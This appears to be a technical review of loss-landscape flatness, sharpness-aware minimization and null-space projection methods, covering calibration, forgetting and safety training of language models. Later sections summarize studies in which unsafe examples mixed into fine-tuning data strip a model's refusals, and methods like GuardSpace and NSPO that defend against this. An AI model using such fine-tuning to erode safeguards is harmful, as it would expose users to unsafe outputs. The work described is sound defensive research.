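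The training loss was neither matched nor reported in these comparisons. SAM also improved accuracy, by four points for the transformer, so the results show the effect of a different training method rather than of a change that keeps the training loss constant. On CIFAR-10, increasing the size of SAM's weight shift first improved calibration and then worsened it.

### When the flattest network is the worst calibrated

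Tan and colleagues also compared sharpness and calibration in a smaller network trained on CIFAR-100. SAM reduced the largest Hessian eigenvalue from 632 to 178 and the ECE from 13.0% to 1.3%, which they take as a sign that sharpness and calibration are related. But focal loss reduced the ECE almost as much, to 1.9%, while lowering the eigenvalue only to 497. Most of the calibration improvement therefore did not require a much flatter solution.

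Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, found cases where the relationship reverses. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten seeds, using the same initial weights and data order for every method. The table shows the average results. The Fisher–Rao norm and relative flatness are sharpness measures designed to be unaffected by rescaling. Despite the name, higher relative flatness means a sharper solution.

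| Training method | Test accuracy | Test ECE | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.0% | 18.6% | 0.03 | 35 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 10.8% | 0.11 | 75 |
| Rotated and cropped images | 88.6% | 7.7% | 3.94 | 2,903 |
| Rotated and cropped images, with SAM | 90.8% | 1.4% | 5.57 | 4,971 |

The sharpest network had the best calibration and the flattest had the worst. Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that sharpness reflects the complexity of the learned function, and that a sharper solution can be better.

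Margin growth is a simpler explanation. Ordinary training fitted essentially all the training images, while the last method in the table reached about 98% training accuracy. If the ordinary network had much larger training margins, it would have been both flatter on the training data and more overconfident on new images. The experiment matched the seeds but not the training loss, so it cannot separate the effect of sharpness from the effect of how closely each network fitted its data.

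### Changing confidence only on unfamiliar data

A data-dependent weight change can alter a network's confidence on new inputs while leaving its training outputs unchanged, at least to first order. Miani, Roy and Hauberg (2024), in *Bayes without Underfitting*, draw random weight changes and remove the part of each that would alter the training outputs. Doing this for the whole training set at once would require inverting a very large matrix, so they remove the part that affects each batch in turn, cycling through the batches until little of the unwanted part remains. A looser version preserves only the loss on each training example.

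They then compare the outputs of many networks altered this way. The networks should agree on the training data, so disagreement is a sign that an input is unfamiliar. In one test, a network trained on pictures of clothing had to distinguish them from handwritten digits, where guessing would again score 0.5. The score was 0.71 using the network's ordinary confidence, 0.86 with the output-preserving changes, and 0.91 with the loss-preserving changes. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, which had to distinguish its usual images from house numbers, the score rose only from 0.874 to 0.881 with the output-preserving changes and fell to 0.863 with the loss-preserving ones.

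For a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the loss-preserving changes reduced the ECE from 13.6% to 10.7% but also lowered accuracy from 72.6% to 71.6%. On CIFAR-10, they lowered test accuracy from 89.4% to 85.5%, so preserving the training loss to first order did not maintain accuracy on new images of the same kind.

These results come from pooling the predictions of many networks, so they do not show that any single altered network is better calibrated than the original. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), a thesis that develops the same approach, reports an example in which the pooled predictions closely resemble those of an ensemble of separately trained networks. The altered networks all start from one trained network, so there is no need to train several.

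## How training chooses among equally good solutions

Training can keep changing a network after its loss has stopped falling. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a small batch of examples, so its steps contain random errors even near a minimum. Under some conditions, these errors slowly move the weights along the set of minimizers, usually towards flatter solutions, while the loss stays almost the same.

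### How noise turns into drift

The toy model f = abx shows the effect exactly. Suppose the only training example has input 1 and target 1, and each training step adds fresh noise to the target, making it 1 + σ or 1 − σ with equal probability. Let r be the model's error against the noisy target and η the step size. One step changes a to a − ηrb and b to b − ηra, so

(new a)² − (new b)² = (1 − η²r²)(a² − b²).

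Each step shrinks the gap between a² and b². Without noise, r soon reaches zero and the shrinking stops wherever the weights first fit the data. Noise keeps r from settling at zero, so the gap keeps shrinking while ab stays close to 1. The weights move along the hyperbola of solutions from sharp ones like (10, 0.1) towards the flattest, (1, 1).

The drift is very slow. With η = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, the sharpness takes about four million steps to fall from 100 to 2.2, whereas ab recovers from a disturbance within a few hundred steps. The average loss against the true target stays at or below about 0.005 throughout, so the drift is loss-neutral at that tolerance.

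Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, proved a local version of this result for networks trained on squared error with noisy labels. Among weight settings with zero training error, the only ones that attract the weights are local minima of

(1/n) Σ ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖²,

where ∇f(xᵢ) lists how fast the output on example i changes with each weight. If the loss is half the mean squared error, this quantity is the trace of the Hessian.

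In the toy model, the drift follows an exact symmetry, so it changes the sharpness but not the function. In larger networks, it can change the function too. Blanc and colleagues fitted a small ReLU network to a few points on a graph. Without label noise, the network stopped at a curve about 5.2 units long. With label noise, it reached near-zero training error, then took much longer to move to a simpler curve about 4.3 units long. Both curves had near-zero training error, but they gave different predictions between the training points.

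### The hidden penalty on sharpness

Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, extended the result from the neighbourhood of one solution to the longer path that training takes. They proved that SGD with label noise behaves as if it were minimizing

L + λR, with λ = ησ²/B,

where L is the training loss without the noise and B is the batch size. If the eigenvalues of the Hessian are h₁, h₂ and so on, the penalty is

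R = −(1/2η) Σ log(1 − ηhᵢ/2).

For small step sizes, R is about a quarter of the Hessian's trace. Larger steps and smaller batches increase λ, which strengthens the penalty. Larger steps also make it weigh more heavily on the sharpest directions. R rises twice as fast when an eigenvalue increases from 1/η as when one increases from near zero, and this rate grows without limit as the eigenvalue approaches 2/η.

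The proof assumes that the network's output varies smoothly with its weights, which excludes ReLU networks. It also assumes that the step size stays below 2 divided by an upper bound on the sharpness, that training starts near weights that fit the data almost perfectly, and that the gradient does not almost vanish where the loss is still well above its minimum. Under these assumptions, the theorem guarantees only that the weights pass close to a point where the gradient of L/λ + R is nearly zero, and that point may not be the flattest solution.

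Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, explain why the drift takes so long. Noise makes the weights bounce from side to side across a valley of low loss. Where the valley widens in one direction, the slopes on both sides point slightly towards the wider part, and nothing pushes the weights back along the valley floor. With step size η, the typical bounce is proportional to √η. The slope along the valley depends on the square of the bounce, so it is proportional to η. Each step multiplies that slope by η, so the weights move along the valley by an amount proportional to η² per step and need on the order of 1/η² steps to move a noticeable distance. Halving the step size therefore makes the drift take about four times as many steps. The analysis by Blanc and colleagues covers only about 1/η^1.6 steps, over which the total movement approaches zero as η does.

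Li and colleagues assume that the minimizers form a smooth surface, that the Hessian has the same number of nonzero eigenvalues everywhere on that surface, and that the step size approaches zero. Their theorem also covers other kinds of noise. Label noise reduces the trace of the Hessian, whereas noise of equal strength in every direction favours a small sum of the logarithms of the nonzero eigenvalues and makes the weights wander randomly along the surface.

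In one setting, the drift provably improves predictions on new data. The data follow a linear rule with d inputs, of which only κ matter, and the model represents each coefficient as u² − v². With label noise, training can recover the rule from a number of examples proportional to κ log d, while gradient descent without noise, started from very large weights, needs a number proportional to d.

### When there is no drift

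Ordinary SGD adds no noise to the labels, so if a network fits every training example exactly under squared error, the gradient is zero on every batch and the weights stop changing. Damian and colleagues note that if SGD starts at a poor solution of this kind, it stays there.

Noise also cannot help when all the solutions are equally flat. In the two-input model f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where both inputs equal the target in training, every gradient points along (1, 1), however noisy the labels are. The difference w₁ − w₂ therefore never changes, and a model with weights (5, −4) will not drift towards the more robust (0.5, 0.5). Flatness is a property of the training loss, so a preference for flat solutions protects other properties only where they happen to correlate with flatness.

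Language models differ from classifiers that fit their data perfectly, because text is unpredictable. Many words can follow "she opened the", so even a model that assigns them exactly the right probabilities has a positive loss and a nonzero gradient on each example. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, used this to prove that ordinary SGD drifts towards a smaller Hessian trace without added label noise. When the model's probabilities are exactly right, the covariance of the gradient noise equals the Hessian, so the theorem of Li and colleagues applies. The result again applies to very small step sizes over a time scale of 1/η² steps. It also assumes fresh data at every step and a network that can match the true probabilities exactly, which no language model does on real text.

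### Learning rate and the edge of stability

Larger step sizes also restrict sharpness in a way that does not depend on noise. Gradient descent with step size η can settle at a minimum only if the sharpness is below 2/η. Each step along a direction with curvature h multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 1 − ηh, so the displacement grows if h is above 2/η.

In practice, sharpness often rises during training until it reaches about this limit, and then hovers there:

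largest eigenvalue ≈ 2/η.

In plain gradient descent, the sharpness of the loss (its curvature in the most curved direction) tends to rise until it hovers near a limit of 2 divided by the step size. Cohen and colleagues described this behavior, the *edge of stability*, in 2021. The limit is 200 for a step size of 0.01 and 20 for a step size of 0.1, so a larger step size, or learning rate, tends to produce a flatter solution. AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, scales the step separately for each weight, so the same formula does not give its limit.

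### Sharpness-aware minimization

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) looks for flat solutions deliberately. Instead of minimizing the loss at the current weights, it minimizes the worst loss within a distance ρ of them:

min over θ of max over ε of L(θ + ε), with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ.

Finding the true maximum would be too expensive, so SAM approximates it in two steps:

1. Compute the gradient and move a distance ρ uphill along it, so that ε = ρ∇L(θ)/‖∇L(θ)‖.
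2. Compute the gradient again at θ + ε, return to θ and update the weights with the second gradient: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ + ε).

Each update needs two gradients, which roughly doubles the cost of training.

The toy model shows why SAM favours flat solutions. Suppose a = 10 and b swings between 0.11 and 0.09, just above and below the value that fits the data. Ordinary gradient descent changes a by −0.011η and then +0.009η, a net change of −0.002η. SAM with ρ = 0.05 changes it by −0.096η and then +0.024η, a net change of −0.072η. The larger weight shrinks 36 times as fast under SAM, which moves the model towards the flat end of the hyperbola.

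Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) does not hold the training loss fixed, so its improvements to calibration may not come from flatness alone. To measure the effect of flatness by itself, researchers have to compare models with equal training loss.

### Language models with equal pretraining loss

Liu and colleagues made such comparisons on text generated from random grammars and other simple models, which let them calculate the lowest possible loss. They trained language models to fill in missing words in this text. To test what a model had learned, they froze it and trained a linear classifier on its internal representations. One of the classifier's tasks was to identify a hidden grammatical symbol used to generate the text.

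After the pretraining loss on new text had levelled off, accuracy on these tasks kept rising, by 1.6 percentage points on one kind of text and 4.0 on another. The Hessian's trace fell during the same period, as the theory predicts. But the models were trained with AdamW, so the theorem about SGD does not strictly apply to them.

Liu and colleagues also trained a model with an extra objective meant to worsen its performance on later tasks without raising its pretraining loss. The table compares this model with an ordinary model of the same size and with a "lookup table", which uses the true word probabilities as its internal representation. The lowest possible pretraining loss was 3.196.

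| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Trained to transfer badly | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The two trained models differ in loss by only 0.002, but their accuracy differs by about seven points. The lookup table has a perfect loss but the worst accuracy. On a third task, the spoiled model's accuracy was 50.2%, compared with 55.7% for the other trained model, and its Hessian trace was 19.3, compared with 8.0.

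This is strong evidence that pretraining loss does not determine how useful a model's representations are, but weaker evidence that flatness makes them useful. The extra objective targeted the representations directly and could have raised the sharpness as a side effect. Liu and colleagues do prove a causal link between flatness and useful representations in one very small case, a one-layer transformer that learns to restore a missing bracket in a balanced sequence. It can do this either by counting brackets or by combining many random features. The flattest solution counts brackets, and only counting transfers to sequences that do not balance.

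Pretraining loss also only partly predicts how well models trained on real text perform after fine-tuning. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared models that differed only in the strength of weight decay during pretraining. Models with lower loss usually performed better after fine-tuning, but some with similar losses performed differently, and in three of the five groups a model with a lower loss could do worse. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found correlations of between −0.38 and −0.88 between validation loss and judged quality within groups of similar fine-tuned models, so loss helps predict quality but leaves much of the variation unexplained.

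Something other than flatness may explain, at least in part, why models with the same pretraining loss perform differently on later tasks. *Nexus* (2026) reports improving that performance at the same loss with a method meant to bring the weights closer to good solutions for many tasks at once. Partway through training a billion-parameter model, the method had also reduced the largest Hessian eigenvalue, a measure of sharpness, from 8.3 to 1.6. The paper does not establish how much of the improvement comes from this closeness and how much from flatness.

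### How curvature affects forgetting

Fine-tuning can make a model forget what it learned in pretraining. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, measure this as the rise in the pretraining loss. If fine-tuning changes the weights by Δ, they approximate the rise as

L(θ + Δ) − L(θ) ≈ ½‖Δ‖²κ, with κ = ΔᵀHΔ/‖Δ‖².

Here κ is the curvature of the pretraining loss in the direction of the change. The formula omits the gradient term of the full expansion because the gradient is small after long pretraining. Halving the curvature halves the forgetting, while halving the distance cuts it to a quarter. The formula also applies to quantization, where Δ is the rounding error.

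One study tested whether flatter models forget less by pretraining models of 20, 60 and 150 million weights on web text with either AdamW or SAM. It then fine-tuned each model on five data sets at many learning rates, because a model can forget less just by learning less. For each amount learned, the study recorded the least forgetting that any run achieved.

SAM gave a better trade-off between fine-tuning loss and pretraining loss than AdamW throughout. The largest reported gain was for a model of 60 million weights, pretrained on 192 billion tokens (words or word fragments) and fine-tuned on code. At the same fine-tuning loss, its pretraining loss rose by about 0.1 with SAM and 0.5 with AdamW. The gain was smallest on instruction data, possibly because that text was more like the pretraining data.

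These models had seen equal amounts of text, but the SAM models often had slightly higher loss before fine-tuning. Earlier work had found that language models become more fragile when pretraining continues for too long, so SAM might help merely by slowing training down. Watts and colleagues therefore compared models with the same pretraining loss, and SAM still led to less forgetting. On three of the data sets, AdamW models became more fragile once their pretraining loss fell to about 3.43, while SAM models kept improving. This is good evidence that two language models with equal loss can differ in how much they forget during later training. However, the models came from separate runs, so the result does not show that moving along a level set can make a fragile model robust.

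Higher peak learning rates reduced forgetting, as the edge of stability would suggest, even when they made the pretraining loss worse. Most training schedules lower the learning rate towards the end. Spreading this phase over the last 20% of training gave the best pretraining loss, but restricting it to the last 5% gave the least forgetting. Using SAM only in this final phase kept much of its benefit and increased training compute by about 10% instead of 100%.

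The formula only partly explains these results. SAM and higher learning rates did reduce the curvature in the direction of fine-tuning, but the formula usually predicted more forgetting than occurred. It was least accurate for AdamW models trained on the most text, where SAM's advantage was greatest. It works better as a rough upper limit on forgetting than as a forecast, and reducing that limit does not guarantee that forgetting will fall in proportion.

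### A test on a larger model

Watts and colleagues also tried the short version on OLMo-2-1B, an open language model with about a billion weights that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. They continued its training for 50 billion tokens, once with AdamW and once with SAM. The two resulting models averaged 43.2 and 42.9 on ten benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They are therefore roughly matched on benchmark performance rather than on pretraining loss.

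After fine-tuning on MetaMath, a set of mathematics problems, the SAM version lost 31% less of its benchmark performance. It lost 22% less after fine-tuning on a second mathematics set and 35% less after fine-tuning on the instruction data. It showed no improvement after fine-tuning on text about music.

Storing the weights in 4 bits produced a 40% reduction, but most of it came from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. The table shows GSM8K separately from the other nine benchmarks.

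| Version of OLMo-2-1B | Average of all ten | GSM8K | Average of the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, full precision | 43.2 | 44.0 | 43.1 |
| SAM, full precision | 42.9 | 42.5 | 43.0 |
| AdamW, 4 bits | 38.9 | 21.6 | 40.8 |
| SAM, 4 bits | 40.6 | 35.2 | 41.2 |

Measured from the AdamW starting point, as in the original comparison, scores on the other nine benchmarks fall by 2.3 points with AdamW and 1.9 with SAM, a drop about 17% smaller. Results from the smaller models give broader support for the effect on quantization. For a model with 60 million weights trained on 24 billion tokens, 4-bit storage raised the pretraining loss by 0.14 with AdamW and 0.08 with SAM, and the gap was wider after longer training.

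### Flatness and unfamiliar data

SAM may also help with data that differ from the training data, although the evidence is less controlled. *Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Schapiro and Zhao, 2024) compared SAM and seven variants with Adam, a standard optimizer closely related to AdamW. Schapiro and Zhao trained small networks on four data sets and tested them, without further training, on shifted versions of those data sets.

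| Test data | Adam | SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Digits rotated by 60 degrees | 25.3% | 26.1% |
| Digits with all pixel values raised | 85.0% | 93.9% |
| Forest types at a different distance from water | 69.8% | 72.3% |
| School portraits from later decades | 86.4% | 87.8% |

The reported average improvement of 4.76% is relative to Adam's accuracy. The average is 3.4 percentage points, or 1.6 without the digits with raised pixel values. SAM also ran with a learning rate ten times as high as Adam's, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the optimizer from that of the learning rate. The comparison also did not match the training loss of the two optimizers.

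Schapiro and Zhao prove an upper bound on the error after the data shifts. The bound includes the solution's sharpness and the distance between the old and new data, but making the solution flatter does not reduce that distance. They acknowledge that low sharpness does not account for all of SAM's benefits.

### Seeking flatness in safety training

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, applied SAM to safety training. They started from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the safer answer more likely relative to the other. They therefore tried to flatten the loss on these preferences rather than the pretraining loss.

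ShaPO restricts SAM's uphill step to a small part of the network. It trains a linear classifier to tell safe answers from unsafe ones using the model's internal representations. It then selects the 1% of neurons whose output directions best match the classifier and perturbs only their weights. In a preliminary test, fewer than 0.5% of neurons accounted for over 80% of the rise in the worst-case loss.

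The table shows how much the choice of neurons mattered for LLaMA-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. It gives the percentage of harmful prompts that led to an unsafe answer, averaged over two automated judges. The unfamiliar prompts came from four benchmarks not used in training.

| Weights that the uphill step changes | Familiar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary DPO) | 20.5% | 22.8% |
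| Randomly chosen neurons | 20.6% | 22.7% |
| All weights | 19.3% | 21.0% |
| Selected neurons | 20.6% | 20.2% |

Choosing the neurons helped on unfamiliar prompts, but the gain was small and did not extend to familiar ones. In ShaPO's best results, the model answered only about 1% of unfamiliar prompts unsafely. Most of that improvement comes from replacing DPO with a variant designed for unreliable preference data. Without ShaPO, that variant reduced unsafe answers to 2.1%, and adding the selective uphill step reduced them to 1.4%.

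Yang and colleagues also estimate how far the weights can move before the model becomes unsafe. If S is the safety loss, τ the highest acceptable value and h the largest curvature among the selected weights, the distance is at most about

√(2(τ − S)/h).

The largest measured eigenvalue was 6.2 with ShaPO, compared with 9.5 with the DPO variant. If the loss is the same, the formula then allows the weights to move about 23% further. But the formula covers only changes to the selected neurons, while fine-tuning can change every weight. The main experiments tested unfamiliar prompts and mislabelled training data, not whether safety survives further fine-tuning. They also did not match the safety loss between methods.

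### Does retained ability mean retained safety?

Watts and colleagues measured pretraining loss and benchmark performance, but they did not test whether a model that refuses harmful requests still refuses them after fine-tuning.

Applying the second-order formula to safety shows why. For a safety loss S, with gradient ∇S and Hessian H_S, the change after fine-tuning is approximately

∇S·Δ + ½ΔᵀH_SΔ.

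The curvature in this expression is that of the safety loss, which can be sharp where the pretraining loss is flat. Suppose fine-tuning moves the weights by 0.1 in a direction where the pretraining loss has a curvature of 2 and the safety loss has a curvature of 200. The pretraining loss rises by 0.01 and the safety loss by 1, even if the gradient of the safety loss is zero. If other training followed the safety training, that gradient may also be far from zero, and then even a very small change in the weights could do harm.

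Whether a method preserves safety also depends on the order of training. Developers usually add refusals after pretraining, so a method that protects what a model learned in pretraining does not necessarily protect its refusals. It may even preserve dangerous knowledge that later training was supposed to suppress.

A direct test would compare a model pretrained with SAM to one pretrained with AdamW. Researchers would give both the same safety training until they refuse equally often and score equally well on ordinary tasks. They would then fine-tune both on harmless data to the same fine-tuning loss, and measure refusals and ability separately. A third model, with SAM applied during safety training, would show whether flattening the safety loss adds any protection.

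## Changing safety behaviour while holding general ability fixed

Developers need not leave the choice among equally good solutions to the noise in training. They can pick a second objective, such as refusing harmful requests, and improve it while limiting how much the network's outputs change on a set of reference data. If S is the loss for the second objective and θ₀ the starting weights, the task is to

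minimize S(θ), subject to f_θ(x) ≈ f_θ₀(x) for every reference input x.

In the two-input model f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, label noise never moves the weights from (5, −4) towards the more robust (0.5, 0.5), but a second objective S = w₁² + w₂² can. The gradient of S at (5, −4) is (10, −8), and its component in the flat direction is (9, −9). Repeated small steps against this component move the weights to (0.5, 0.5) while keeping the training loss at zero.

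A language model's general ability is too broad to write down as a constraint, so researchers use the model's outputs or loss on a sample of ordinary text as a proxy.

### Null-space projection in one layer

Most of a language model's weights belong to linear layers, which multiply their inputs by a matrix W. Suppose a developer runs the reference texts through the model and collects one layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix K, with one column per token. The layer's outputs are then WK. After an update D they are

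(W + D)K = WK + DK,

so the outputs stay the same exactly when DK = 0.

A training update G will not usually satisfy this condition, but a projector P can remove the part that violates it:

1. Compute KKᵀ and find its eigenvectors and eigenvalues.
2. Keep the eigenvectors whose eigenvalue is zero, and make them the columns of a matrix Û.
3. Set P = ÛÛᵀ and apply the update GP instead of G.

This works because an eigenvector u with eigenvalue zero satisfies ‖Kᵀu‖² = uᵀKKᵀu = 0. So u is at right angles to every column of K, which gives PK = 0 and therefore GPK = 0.

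For example, suppose a layer has two inputs and one output, and every reference input is a multiple of (3, 4). The direction at right angles to these inputs is (0.8, −0.6), so P has rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36). If safety training produces the update G = (1, 0), the projected update is (0.64, −0.48). The table shows how each update changes the layer's output.

| Input | Change under G | Change under GP |
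|---|---|---|
| (3, 4), from the reference data | 3 | 0 |
| (4, 1), from a harmful prompt | 4 | 2.08 |
| (6, 8), from another harmful prompt | 6 | 0 |

The reference output no longer changes, and about half of the effect on the first harmful prompt remains. The second harmful prompt points in the same direction as the reference data at this layer, so safety training cannot change how the layer responds to it.

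If every layer satisfies its own version of the constraint and no other weights change, the network gives the same outputs on the reference texts. The first layer's outputs stay the same, so the second layer's inputs do too, and so on. This holds for updates of any size.

Real data, however, rarely leave an exact null space. If the reference inputs are (3, 4) and (3, 4.1), the eigenvalues of KKᵀ are about 50.8 and 0.0018, so every nonzero update changes at least one output. Treating 0.0018 as zero allows updates along one direction, and an update of length 1 along it changes each output by about 0.03. Many layers of Llama-3-8B take 4,096 numbers as input, and a thousand texts contain far more tokens than that, so an exact null space is unlikely there too. Practical methods therefore need a cutoff below which an eigenvalue counts as zero, and this cutoff sets the tolerance of the move.

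The optimizer can also undo the projection. Adam rescales the gradient separately for each weight, and its first step moves all the weights by about the same amount. Adam would turn the projected gradient (0.64, −0.48) into a multiple of (1, −1), which changes the output for the input (3, 4). The projection has to come after this rescaling, or be part of the layer itself.

### Functionally invariant paths

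Raghavan, Tharwat and colleagues (2024), in *Engineering flexible machine learning systems by traversing functionally invariant paths*, treat the whole network at once. They measure the length of a small weight change δ by how much it changes the network's outputs. If Jₓ is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs for input x with respect to the weights, the outputs change by about Jₓδ. The squared length of δ is then

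δᵀGδ, where G is the average of JₓᵀJₓ over the reference data.

G is a Riemannian metric, like those used to define sharpness independently of the choice of coordinates. A weight change in the null space of G has length zero under G. Because G depends on the current weights, a direction that has length zero at the start of a path may have nonzero length further along.

Each step of the path looks for the δ that minimizes

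δᵀGδ + β∇S·δ,

with a limit on the ordinary size of δ. The first term penalizes changes to the reference outputs, the second rewards progress on the new objective, and β sets the balance between them. Without the size limit, the step along an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue g would be −βs/(2g), where s is the slope of S in that direction. For equal slopes, the weights move 100 times as far where g is 0.01 as where it is 1. Where g is zero, only the size limit stops them. The algorithm then recomputes G and ∇S at the new weights and takes another step.

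The same procedure serves different purposes depending on the objective:

- **Continual learning**, or learning new tasks without forgetting old ones. S is the loss on the new task, and the reference data come from the earlier tasks.
- **Sparsity**, or setting many weights to zero to make the network cheaper to run. S is the distance from the current weights to a network with the desired share of zeros.
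- **Adversarial robustness.** The researchers took several networks from such paths and pooled their predictions.

Raghavan and colleagues report results comparable to or better than existing methods in all three areas. They tested convolutional image classifiers, vision transformers and the language model BERT. The existing methods included low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each chosen layer. The robustness result was obtained with a group of networks, so it does not show that a path leads from a fragile network to a single robust one.

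Mathematically, the framework's path keeps changes to the network's outputs small on the reference data, but it does not protect information that those data do not use. This is a weaker claim than the one in Caltech's *New algorithm enables neural networks to learn continuously*, which describes the framework as a way to modify a network without losing information it has already encoded.

### Safety training in the null space of general tasks

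Safety training often makes a language model worse at other things, a problem researchers call the alignment tax. In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this by projecting the safety gradient in each layer. Their method, NSPO, builds on GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a safety classifier scores them, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely.

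GRPO normally includes a penalty for moving the model's output probabilities away from those of the original model. NSPO drops this penalty and relies on the projector instead. Niu and colleagues built the projector from 1,000 examples of common-sense instructions, mathematics and code, and treated eigenvalues up to 0.0005 as zero. The projector therefore keeps each layer's output on these examples fixed, within that tolerance.

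They also prove that a small enough projected step cannot make the safety objective worse. To first order, the improvement is proportional to the squared size of the projected gradient. If the safety gradient lies entirely in the protected directions, the projected gradient is zero and the step does not change the model. The proof assumes plain gradient steps, so it does not cover Adam.

They trained Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 11,000 prompts, 40% of a public safety data set, while the competing methods used all of it. The table shows the average percentage of prompts that led to a harmful answer across seven safety benchmarks, and the average result across seven ability benchmarks. DPO-S is direct preference optimization with safety labels. W-DOOR trains the model to refuse and to unlearn harmful answers, and BFPO balances safety against helpfulness.

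| Method | Llama: harmful answers | Llama: ability | Qwen: harmful answers | Qwen: ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 7.7 | 43.6 | 10.7 | 58.9 |
| DPO-S | 4.3 | 38.9 | 11.3 | 58.5 |
| W-DOOR | 6.3 | 40.8 | 3.8 | 42.5 |
| BFPO | 6.7 | 44.2 | 8.0 | 59.1 |
| NSPO | 3.1 | 43.0 | 3.2 | 59.1 |

NSPO was the safest on average for both models and lost little or no ability. W-DOOR was nearly as safe on Qwen but lost 16 points of ability. BFPO, helped by training data about helpfulness, kept slightly more ability than NSPO on Llama but improved safety much less.

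Most of the harmful answers came from one benchmark, SORRY-Bench, which covers 44 kinds of risk. NSPO reduced Llama's rate of harmful answers on it from 34% to 17%. On the other six benchmarks, the rate averaged only 3.3% before NSPO and 0.8% after. The models had already had safety training, so the experiment shows that NSPO can strengthen existing refusals but doesn't show whether it can create them in a model that has none.

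The ability scores give partial evidence that the protection extends beyond the reference sample. The sample's mathematics examples come from GSM8K, which is also one of the ability benchmarks, so the GSM8K score is a weak test of this. But on MMLU and SuperGPQA, two broad tests of knowledge, neither model's score fell by as much as one point. The largest loss was 2.9 points, for Llama on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions.

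Further experiments confirm that the projector matters. Without either the projector or the usual penalty, GRPO made the models safe but greatly reduced their ability. Restoring the penalty recovered the ability but lost much of the safety. NSPO, which uses the projector, kept most of both. Enlarging the reference sample from about 500 to 2,000 examples tended to preserve more ability but produce smaller safety gains, because each new example can shrink the null space. Raising the cutoff had the opposite effect.

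*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) imposes a much looser constraint. Sun and colleagues take a few small data sets, covering areas such as reasoning, coding and truthfulness, and compute the gradient of the average loss on each. They then remove the part of every safety gradient that lies along these reference gradients. Each data set therefore rules out at most one direction among billions. A small step leaves the average losses unchanged to first order, but the outputs on individual examples can still change. They recompute the reference gradients periodically because the directions to protect change during training.

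They applied this constraint to supervised safety training followed by DPO. The average gain across their safety and ability benchmarks rose from 34.0% to 42.7% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 19.7% to 33.0% on Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. They do not claim that the constraint preserves ability in general, and they regard conflicting gradients as only one cause of the alignment tax. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) points to another cause, which removing the conflict between gradients would not correct. Supervised training makes the model imitate complete answers it would not have written itself, which spreads the changes over the whole answer instead of concentrating them in the part that determines whether the model complies.

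*DNAlign* (2026) applies the same kind of projector while the model is running. The projector filters safety signals added to the model's internal state so that they do not disturb how the model handles neutral prompts.

### Protecting refusals while the model learns a new task

In *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead protect the model's behaviour on harmful prompts while fine-tuning teaches it something else. In their method, GuardSpace, the columns of the matrix, here called X, are now a layer's inputs on harmful prompts that the original model refuses.

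GuardSpace builds on LoRA, where the correction to a frozen matrix W is the product of two thin matrices, B and A. GuardSpace inserts the projector into the layer, which then computes

(W′ + BAP)X, with W′ = W − B₀A₀P,

where B₀ and A₀ are the starting values of B and A. Subtracting B₀A₀P ensures that the layer starts out identical to the original. Since PX = 0, its output on the harmful prompts remains WX whatever values B and A take later. The projector is part of the layer, so this guarantee does not depend on the optimizer.

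A second component sets the starting values of the trainable matrices B and A. It splits the layer's weights into parts and ranks them by how much they contribute to the outputs on harmful prompts. The 128 parts that contribute least are used to initialise B and A, and the rest stay frozen.

Zhang and colleagues built the projector from 520 prompts. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on three tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, sorting news by topic, and solving the maths problems in GSM8K. They also fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-IT on GSM8K. To simulate an attack, they mixed unsafe examples into the training data (10% in the main GSM8K runs). The table shows the percentage of answers to unseen malicious prompts that an automated classifier judged unsafe, and the accuracy on the new task.

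| Method | Llama-2, three tasks: unsafe | Accuracy | Three models, GSM8K: unsafe | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.4 | 35.8 | 3.1 | 46.7 |
| LoRA | 40.5 | 67.5 | 45.3 | 53.3 |
| Safe LoRA | 17.6 | 64.7 | 17.5 | 50.3 |
| AsFT | 8.1 | 67.9 | 8.8 | 54.5 |
| GuardSpace | 2.4 | 69.8 | 3.2 | 54.5 |

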